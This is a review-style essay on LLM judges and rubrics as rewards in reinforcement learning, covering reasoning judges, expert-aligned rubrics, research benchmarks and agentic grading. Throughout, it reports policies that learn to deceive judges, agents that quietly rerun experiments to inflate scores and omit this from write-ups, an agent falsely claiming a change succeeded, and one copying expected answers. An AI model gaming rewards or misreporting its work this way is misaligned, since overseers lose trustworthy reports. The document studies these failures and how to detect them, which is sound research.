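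CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because it is known when each exploit began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy rewards, but never sees the gold score or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy might be exploiting, measures how often that feature appears, and then searches for the step where it took hold. The best version found all six exploits, estimated when they began to within 20 steps on average, and cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read samples from each step separately missed three of the six. If such an agent also worked on real judges, developers could catch an exploit early and repair the judge before continuing. But every log in the test came from a run with one planted bias that the policy had exploited, so the test doesn't measure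 how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run with no exploit.

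## Whether judges that reason first are harder to exploit

A developer can try to improve a judge without making it larger by having it write out its reasoning before it gives a grade. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether this makes the judge harder to exploit. They used another judge, the "gold" judge, to score the trained policies. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored much higher than policies trained against judges that output only a score, but the best-scoring policy had learned to deceive the gold judge as well as the judge it was trained against.

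### Training with and without reasoning

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. It reasoned at length about each answer in a large dataset and scored it from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues then used about 164,000 of these examples to train Qwen3 models to imitate it. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well as its score, a method called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning, where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the prediction:

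reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² ÷ 81

A prediction three points off earns 0.89, and a malformed one earns −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to produce properly formatted answers.

Three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies reached the maximum proxy reward of 9 while their gold scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' 2022 findings.

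Under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the proxy reward also approached its maximum, but this time the gold score rose with it, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak gold score than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined.

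Liu, Yu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and was instead writing text that led judges to give it high scores. The judges' instructions already included a warning about manipulation, but it did not prevent this. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this behavior did not help either.

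The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 79.8% for o4-mini. On harder, more technical prompts, it won 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored lower.

### Two explanations for a closed gap

These runs succeeded by the usual measure, because the gap between the proxy and gold scores closed. But when the gold score comes from another judge, the gap can close either because the answers improved or because both judges have the same weakness.

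A growing gap is more informative. As *Rubric Dropout* points out, a fixed bias in either judge moves that judge's whole curve up or down, but can't make the gold score fall while the proxy reward rises. When that happens, the relationship between the answers and at least one judge's scores must have changed. But if the policy learns to exploit a weakness that both judges share, both scores rise and no gap appears.

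The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so they were likely to share its weaknesses. An answer that exploited a flaw in a reasoning judge had a good chance of exploiting the same flaw in the gold judge. Learning from the gold judge can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and also gave the answers high marks. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they are not fully independent.

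Suppose a developer sees both judges' average scores rise from 5 to 8 during a run. Three checks would help to find out why:

- **Mix in questions with known answers, and hide those answers from the judges.** If the judges accept more and more answers while accuracy stays flat, the policy is exploiting them.
- **Have people grade early and late answers without knowing which is which.** Real improvement should survive this, although people can share a judge's weakness for confident, fluent prose.
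- **Regrade with a judge from another family that can look things up.** If most of the gain disappears, the first two judges probably share a weakness. If the gain remains, that is weaker evidence of quality, because the third judge may share the weakness too.

Reading the answers was enough in this case because the policy had stopped doing the task, but it would help much less with subtler errors.

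Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how much known answers can reveal. Wang trained small policies on grade-school mathematics problems, with a judge's opinion of each solution as the only reward. The judges did not see the correct answers and did not reason first. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps:

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
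|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every run appears to improve if you ignore the last column. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted from a larger policy, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

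Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so it was able to learn from these problems. The smaller one showed no clear gain. Its flat accuracy under the strongest judge may therefore have had nothing to do with that judge, but the weakest judges almost certainly contributed to the steep falls in accuracy under them.

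The method is limited in open-ended training because a policy could exploit the judge on essays while actually solving the mathematics problems. The known-answer questions therefore need to resemble the rest of the work.

### What made the reasoning judges work

Liu, Yu and colleagues changed the judges' training to find out what mattered. The agreement score measures how closely a judge matched the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, with 100 as a perfect match:

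| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | low |
| 4B, reasoning with distillation | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | low |
| 8B, reasoning with distillation | 89.3 | high |

Distillation was essential. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, rewarded only for giving the right score, were exploited in the same way as judges that did not reason.

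Longer reasoning also helped. Three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before each score. Policies trained against the 43-token version exploited it most severely. The 200-token version did better, but the 982-token version led to the highest gold scores on average.

The rubrics were less useful. The gold judge wrote one for each prompt, and they raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. Once the judge was trained, they added only about two points, and policies still exploited it. Liu, Yu and colleagues don't establish why. One likely reason is that the gold judge wrote each rubric before the policies had found their exploits. The trained judge also had to turn the whole rubric into one score without working through it. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that mark each criterion separately,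 as those in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments did.

A bigger problem is that all these comparisons measure success by the gold score. If a policy gets a high gold score through deception, the comparison shows which training judge best reproduces the gold judge's preferences, including its flaws, rather than which judge is hardest to exploit.

Better evidence comes from how fast the proxy reward rose. Policies took longer to get high scores from the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge than from its non-reasoning counterpart, and longer from the judge that wrote 200 tokens than from the one that wrote 43. This is probably because reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit, though not safe to train against indefinitely. A noisier reward could also slow a policy down.

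### Contrary results and larger judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result in creative writing. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, then trained policies on the judges' choices. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit.

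At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test. But policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, these policies led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on whether the verdict was right, without distilled reasoning, so those judges most resemble the ones that failed in the Meta and Yale experiment. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the same family as the training judges, so it may have scored policies trained with similar judges higher. When a larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge won 42, which is no better than chance.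 In one setting, 94% of the stories from that judge's best checkpoint opened with the same line, despite the checkpoint's high gold rating.

The results give some support to the pessimists' claim that stronger policies exploit a judge sooner. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for the largest policy (8 billion parameters), around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and at about step 460, near the end of the run, for the two smaller ones. But against the verdict-only judge, larger policies reached higher ratings without this early decline.

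Another possibility is that reasoning helps only when the judge's reasons are sound. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost identical scores on three judging benchmarks. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because it used bullet points. A policy trained on that judgment could learn to add bullet points instead of being sympathetic.

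Lai and colleagues then rewarded judges only when the verdict was right and the reasons matched a reference, usually one written by Gemini 3 Pro. A policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge of this kind averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 when the judge was rewarded for the verdict alone and 53.9 before the policy was trained. All of the gain over the untrained policy came from the three benchmarks that use model judges. On the five that programs can grade, its average fell slightly. This leaves open how much of the improvement was real, though it isn't proof of exploitation, because training on chat prompts need not improve mathematics or code.

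A weak judge may even do worse when it explains itself first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, most consistently with the smaller judge, though many of the differences were only a point or two. They suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

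Experiments with much larger judges have not settled whether reasoning first makes a judge harder to exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that reasoning made one large judge more accurate by the end of training and another less accurate. In *QUBRIC* (2026), judges with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a frontier commercial model all produced policies of similar quality, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those grades are accurate, a larger judge would not have relieved any bottleneck there.

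### Why judging benchmarks predict training poorly

These experiments support Plesner and colleagues' finding that testing judges on a fixed set of answers before a training run can be a poor way to choose between them. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9), but led to much lower gold scores. Raychev and colleagues found that one of their reasoning judges trained a better policy when they stopped the judge's training early, at 79.2% accuracy instead of 82.3%.

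This is partly because the fixed answers come from models that were not trained against the judge, so they don't include the exploits a policy will find.

Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that some wrong rankings don't harm training and a few even help. Measures that give more weight to harmful errors usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but sometimes still only weakly.

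A less accurate judge can also give the policy more to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B score each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings they tested, but the resulting policies did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores produced fewer ties, so more prompts gave GRPO a training signal.

Checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts may make a better test. Among the judges that Lai and colleagues compared, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's later performance. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. But they compared very few judges and had trained several of them to give sound reasons, so the test still needs to be tried on judges from other developers.

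### The computing cost

Running a reasoning judge can take as much computing power as training the policy. In each run with a reasoning judge, Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 A100 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours, half of them for judging. The researchers also limited reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the computing power needed to train and run them, while non-reasoning judges went up to 14 billion.

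Comparing answers in pairs takes even more computing. A group of eight answers needs eight separate scores but contains 28 pairs, and training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware. The Llama policy trained this way won 90.8% of Arena-Hard's creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It also learned to deceive the judge, so the extra computing raised its score without improving its answers.

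## Whether quality in writing and research can be put into a grader

Rubrics suit medical questions fairly well, because physicians can usually list what a good answer should contain. Writing and research are harder to grade. Two good editors can disagree about a paragraph without either being wrong, and an original idea may be unlike anything in the examples a grader learned from. A scientific claim can also take years to prove true or false, and the training run will be over by then.

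### Expert writing as an answer key

In September 2026, Meta researchers reported in a post called *Towards RL for Superhuman Text* that language-model judges usually prefer AI-written passages to expert ones. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the test. The team cut one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement. A judge then compared the two versions in both orders. The replacement won between 63.5% and 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Length doesn't explain the preference, because the team told the model to stay within about 15% of the original's word count.

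Rubrics strengthened the preference for the AI version, which scored higher every time when GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics improved medical answers, but a paper's introduction is good partly because of what it omits. Meta found that its initial rubrics tended to penalize experts for deliberate omissions and reward breadth and fluency.

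Meta's remedy is to treat the expert's version as the right answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a later Meta paper, explains the method, which is called reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR):

1. Collect expert human writing and split each passage into a context and a continuation.
2. Have the current model write its own continuation from the same context.
3. Learn to write rubrics that score the human continuation as far above the model's as possible.
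4. Train the model against those rubrics.
5. Repeat with the improved model until the rubrics can no longer find a gap.

For the third step, Meta revised the instructions that a model follows when it writes rubrics. In a first check on 52 sections, human versions initially scored 4.2 lower than model versions on papers held out from the revision. The human versions scored higher from the fourth round of revision, and after seven rounds they were ahead by 2.76. The new instructions therefore worked on the held-out papers, though there were only five.

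This method removes much of the work of retraining a grader because it labels each new answer automatically, by assuming that the expert's version is better. That assumption is reasonable while the model writes badly, but it becomes less reliable as the model improves. If the model writes a clearer introduction than the expert did, the method will still search for a rubric that marks it down. The method could bring a model close to expert level, but it has no examples of anything better.

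The rubrics may also pick up whatever difference is easiest to detect. The forum post *on slop 1* separates two faults that people call slop: weak thinking and a recognizable AI style. A rubric could penalize only the style, and training would then make the weak thinking harder to notice. Sag describes a similar problem among human readers in *The unwritten and the unread*. As a law professor who reads 60 to 80 submissions a year for two academic roundtables, he finds that a paper's contribution gets harder to evaluate as competent-sounding prose gets easier to produce.

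### How far 38 judgments go

Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 produced the reported scores using the learned rubrics, on a scale where the human version scores 10. After two rounds, the best version of the model scored 9.60 on paper sections under the least favorable of three learned rubrics. Separate training on stories raised its story score from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the next-best model's 6.8. Meta concedes that these rubrics may still favor its own model, so scoring with a different judge removes only part of the problem.

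People compared writing from the trained and untrained models only 38 times, without knowing which model had written which. The researchers preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections written for their own papers, and readers preferred it in 19 of 20 comparisons of stories. Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, announced that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)".

The training almost certainly produced text that these readers liked better than the untrained model's. If they had no real preference, a result at least as good as 16–2 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, and one at least as good as 19–1 about once in 50,000. But none of the 38 judgments compared the trained model with an expert. A reader could prefer the trained model to the untrained one every time and still prefer the expert's original to both. For the same reason, these judgments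 don't show that the original judges were wrong to prefer the AI versions.

Authors know what a section of their paper was meant to do, which helps them judge it. But these authors also worked on the project. Meta says the untrained model often turned an introduction into a short summary of the whole paper, so an author could probably tell which version was which even with the labels hidden.

In a better test, outside experts would choose between the trained model's section and the original, with many more comparisons. A 9–9 tie in 18 comparisons would be compatible with a true win rate from 26% to 74%. A tie in 400 would narrow that range to about 45% to 55%.

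The method also worked much less well on Wikipedia articles, where training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9, although it was grading its own writing, and two other frontier models scored 7.2. Meta partly blames the Qwen judge it used in training. If that is right, the grader was the bottleneck for this kind of writing, and repeating the run with a stronger judge should raise the score much more.

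### Writing a rubric for a research report

Grading a research report requires a rubric informed by knowledge of the subject, which model judges often lack. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) attributes their poor performance on scientific writing partly to developers optimizing them for general-purpose benchmarks with fixed criteria. Rubrics that a model writes from memory have a similar weakness, and tend to reward clarity and coherence but miss the facts that matter.

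Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat writing the rubric as a research task. In their method, DR-Rubric, a model first searches over several rounds, using what it has found to choose the next search, and collects relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes. It then turns this evidence into short criteria. For a report on efficient alternatives to standard attention, a component of language models, one criterion might require at least two methods, and another might forbid a particular false claim about how much computation standard attention needs. The reward is the unweighted share of criteria that a judge marks as met. *DR Tulu* (2025), another system for research reports, weights its criteria and lets the judge award half credit.

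Mei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 questions per round and varied only the source of the rubrics. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test research reports, and GPQA has an answer key:

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Existing benchmarks | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
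| GPT-5, after searching | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini, after searching | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| The policy itself, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 |

The GPT-5 rubrics raised both report scores by about four points, but the benchmarks' own rubrics raised them almost as much. The comparison also didn't include rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without searching, so it can't show how much the searching helped. The gains on GPQA are reassuring, since a policy can't raise that score by writing answers that a judge rates too highly.

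Mei and colleagues call a rubric "verifiable" if it contains a numerical threshold, such as "≥ 40", even if the threshold is wrong or a program can't check the answer. By this definition, 96.4% of the GPT-5 rubrics are verifiable, compared with 2.1% of the benchmark rubrics. Policies trained with the two sets of rubrics were almost equally good, so the thresholds don't seem to have mattered much.

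Rubrics that the policy wrote for itself worked for a few rounds and then failed badly. As a stress test, Mei and colleagues kept training a 30-billion-parameter model this way. In the fourth round, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth, training broke down completely. They think each distorted policy wrote worse rubrics for the next round, so the errors compounded. The share of rewards at or near the minimum or maximum had risen from 5% to 20% in the third round, a warning one round before the scores fell. Optimists can point out that a developer watching this signal would have stopped in time, but stopping also ends the improvement that was supposed to let the grader keep up with the policy.

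### Claims that no source can settle

A rubric writer can't find out by searching whether a new idea is right. *DEEPRUBRIC* requires every factual criterion to rest on evidence the system has already collected, and the model that checks the rubrics may not add knowledge of its own. This is a sensible way to keep out invented criteria, but it leaves no factual criterion for a claim that nobody has investigated. *DEEPRUBRIC* also allows logical criteria, which need no evidence and can reward sound reasoning about a new idea, but many well-reasoned ideas turn out to be false.

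Such a rubric may even penalize a correct discovery. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A rubric based on the medical literature of the time could easily have marked down a report that blamed bacteria, which turned out to cause many ulcers.

Staying close to the sources doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a question with a known answer either. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using word-based measures of the qualities judges look for that take little compute. The models learned to copy the documents. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the answers they stated themselves were right 21% of the time, down from 51% before training. A judge without an answer key would still rate the copied text as highly faithful to its sources.

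When a claim can be checked only by waiting, the reward arrives too late to be much use. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait a month for an experiment, the run would take almost 870 years. Developers therefore need something they can measure sooner.

One substitute is a reviewer's opinion, which an automated reviewer can supply in minutes. But *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation". Another substitute is finished research. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Meta researchers extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write plans and grade them itself, without running any experiments. Because the original authors had carried out their research, the rubrics draw on some experience of what works. But these rubrics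 probably favor plans that resemble what the original authors did, and a better plan they never considered could score lower.

Experts can also grade agents on questions they have just answered themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. The authors knew the answers, which the agents could not have read. The accompanying article is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. This method avoids the wait, but it requires experts who have just spent months on the same question, so it can produce an occasional gold-standard score but not millions of rewards.

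### Asking a model to rediscover a result

Epoch AI's InnovationEval replaces the authors' opinion with a measured result. It tests whether an agent can make a discovery comparable to one made by people that the model has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report on the first task, inventing a new way to train a language model after pretraining. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

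GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the gain from each agent's technique over a strong existing method with the gain from SDPO. By a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. After adjusting for both, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

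The reruns show that research can be hard to grade even when its result is a number. Results vary randomly from run to run, so an agent can make a useless technique look good by repeating it and reporting the best score. If the variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Both agents' transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its own. A reward based on the reported score would teach a policy to do more of this. A developer could prevent much of it by rerunning the final technique independently, though this would take more compute.

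In the full report, Owen (2026) answers the title question with "No", partly because the agents scored low and partly because their write-ups were misleading, so people had to check everything they claimed. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 fell short of the SDPO paper's result even though their training data probably included the paper. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

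This is still only one hard task. SDPO is a success that its inventors chose to publish, and a typical researcher with the same budget might not match it either. Models also do better on more routine work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% in Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks.

Tests like this are hard to use for training. Newer models had already seen SDPO by the time Epoch AI finished its report, so each task is useful only for a limited time. One group of 16 attempts, the group size used in R1-Zero's training, would take 48,000 GPU-hours.

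### Research with a number to aim at

Agents do better when the problem is fixed and each experiment returns a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used eight such tasks to measure how well models design AI experiments and learn from the results. Each model decided what to try, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. An agent that reached an expert's score with half the compute counted as having twice the expert's experimental taste. Measured against the best expert attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experimental taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

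This is more direct evidence than the AI Futures Project had when it inferred research taste from the speed of AI progress. It supports optimism about research with a measurable outcome, where a developer can reward results without a judge. But the rate of improvement depends on the measure. Compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final performance has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

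Other benchmarks cover more stages of model development in the same way. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, which include building, filtering and augmenting training data. OpenRSI turns open model-development projects into tasks with fixed verifiers and scores agents against the human recipe. One run of its sample pretraining task takes 18,432 hours on H100 processors, so a group of 16 attempts would take almost 295,000. TasteVal limits an attempt to 40 H100-hours, so a group of 16 would take at most 640. Training on measurable research will therefore favor questions that short experiments can answer.

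It is hard to say what percentage of research this covers, because that would require an agreed list of what researchers do. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after the US government's database of occupations. Sherburn's definition of research taste gives a rough idea of what is missing. It includes picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and TasteVal covers only the last two. Originality matters most in choosing the problem, which is also where a judge has the least evidence to work with.

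How much a grader can measure also varies by field. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, and machine-learning researchers can measure training loss, but a historian's new interpretation of a revolution has no comparable score. Even in machine learning, a technique that lowers loss in a small model is useful mainly if it also works in a large one. The small experiment provides a reward within hours, but the developer may not learn whether the technique works at scale until someone pays for the large run.

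## How long agentic tasks change the grading problem

An agent that spends hours moving files, sending messages and updating databases gives a grader far more to examine than an essay does. It may make hundreds of tool calls and then report in a short message that the job is done. Pessimists expect judges to credit work they could not inspect, and policies to learn to exploit this. Optimists reply that an agent, unlike a writer, changes files and records as it works, and that a program can often check those changes.

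### One late score for the whole attempt

GRPO spreads credit evenly over an attempt, so a single score after 500 tool calls doesn't indicate which calls mattered. Success also becomes rare as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result. It would complete a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. With 16 attempts at each 500-step task, about nine groups in ten would contain no success, and a pass-or-fail reward would provide no training signal for those groups. Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, so their success rate falls less steeply.

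Partial credit helps, and so does choosing tasks that the policy sometimes completes. Developers can also trace the score back to particular steps. *VICT* (2026) does this, but only for tasks that already have a verifier with several parts. In a flight-booking task, the verifier might check that the booking exists, fits the budget and follows the right route. *VICT* gives credit for each check to the actions that satisfied it, and improves substantially on GRPO in simulated household and shopping tasks.

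*StraTA* (2026) has the policy judge its own steps and adds the result to the outcome reward with a small weight. GPT-5.5 audited 200 attempts in each of two environments and found no confirmed case of the policy pretending to make progress. This finding is encouraging, although the auditor was another language model.

### Records that judges cannot read properly

Judges get worse as the record of an attempt gets longer. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges choosing the better of two attempts were fairly steady on records below 4,000 tokens. Above 32,000 tokens their accuracy fell sharply, and several did worse than chance. Some failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of an attempt if it followed a long series of helpful steps. Cursor's training attempts can be several times longer than 32,000 tokens.

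Showing the judge only the end of the record avoids the length problem but hides most of the evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in runs at a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge, given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because the text it was given was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. This is probably close to the best case, since real logs are messier than those from a scripted desk with one planted fault.

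Some files also don't reach the judge intact. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that Scale AI built for agents that use office software. The researchers gave a judge a financial memo they knew was perfect, and the memo scored only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge still marked the chart items as correct, but noted that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". After the researchers added a model that could read images, the same memo scored 0.98. The new setup also caught a frontier model that had drawn a loss as a gain, and gave its work 0.35.

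This is a clear example of the mechanism pessimists describe. A policy that earned credit for charts the judge could not read would have no reason to make them accurate. The repair was simple, which favors the optimists, but the researchers could see from the low overall score that something was wrong. If the judge had credited everything it could not read, the perfect memo would have scored close to 1 and this test would have missed the problem.

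Developers can let the judge check the live environment instead of only reading a log, as one system described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) does. Another system in the survey trains the agent to collect screenshots as evidence, which gives the judge less to read but also lets the agent choose what the judge sees. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), extra tools helped only some judges, and a judge could confirm that the requested file existed but miss an action that should have disqualified the attempt.

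Tuning the judge on attempts with known outcomes may make it pass fewer failed attempts. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) revised a small judge's rubric this way in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. The share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of just three attempts.

Better judging seems worth the effort in at least one kind of agentic training. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), more accurate judges produced better smartphone agents. Benchmarks for judges predicted training results much less well for chat and writing. Phone tasks usually have a definite outcome, which may explain the difference.

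### Checking what the agent changed

ThinkingBox, a testing and training system from Microsoft, puts the optimists' reply into practice. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, record the preference and close the support ticket correctly. A program then compares the whole database with the expected result. The database can't show whether the agent warned the guest that the room is subject to availability, so a judge answers that one yes-or-no question.

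Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, trained Qwen3.8-27B with this kind of grading. They used 187 training tasks, eight attempts per group and a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. On 507 separate tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support, the model's average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, with gains of 4 to 15 points in all five business areas. To get a useful signal from such a sparse reward, the researchers first tested candidate tasks on the model before this training and dropped those it almost always passed or almost always failed.

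The database check catches many failures that a weaker grader would miss. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had called at least one tool meant to change records and had ended the conversation normally, so a grader that checked only for those two things would have judged the work complete. In one failure, an employee asked for broader access to an internal application. The tool returned an error because he already had read-only access, but the agent told him it had made the change.

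These results are good evidence that a long agentic task can do without a learned reward. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended tasks, because Li and colleagues excluded any workflow with more than one defensible outcome. The final message is also ungraded on 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent that did the work correctly but described it wrongly would still pass.

### Grading the result or the steps

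Microsoft recommends grading an agent's results because there are many good ways to do a job. A test that required four tool calls in a fixed order would fail an agent that sensibly looked at a support ticket first. *StateForge* (2026) applies the same approach to training by rewarding the required changes to the environment and penalizing unintended ones, whatever steps the agent takes.

But the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it, so *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges assess progress toward each subgoal over hundreds of steps. An agent that reads confidential salary files to finish a report may produce the same report as one that doesn't. Shi and colleagues found an agent that skipped the analysis for two financial risk reports and copied the expected answers from a file. The reports looked perfect and passed, and only the record of the agent's actions revealed the copying.

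Agents can also exploit rewards for individual steps. Some judges in *Aligning Agents via Planning* marked down direct answers and preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls. A policy trained against such a judge would probably learn to take unnecessary steps. It therefore seems safer to reward results and use the steps mainly to detect forbidden actions. Shi and colleagues similarly separate repairing a rubric that agents can game from flagging attempts that show evidence of cheating.

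### Expert rubrics in a simulated company

Many agentic tasks end in an answer that a database comparison can't grade. To test whether a judge's scores work as rewards for such tasks, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CoreCraft*, trained the 357-billion-parameter model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts. The model attempted each task 16 times, using 23 tools to search and change the company's records. GPT-5-mini judged each final response against a rubric written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On 150 other tasks, the model's rate of meeting every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

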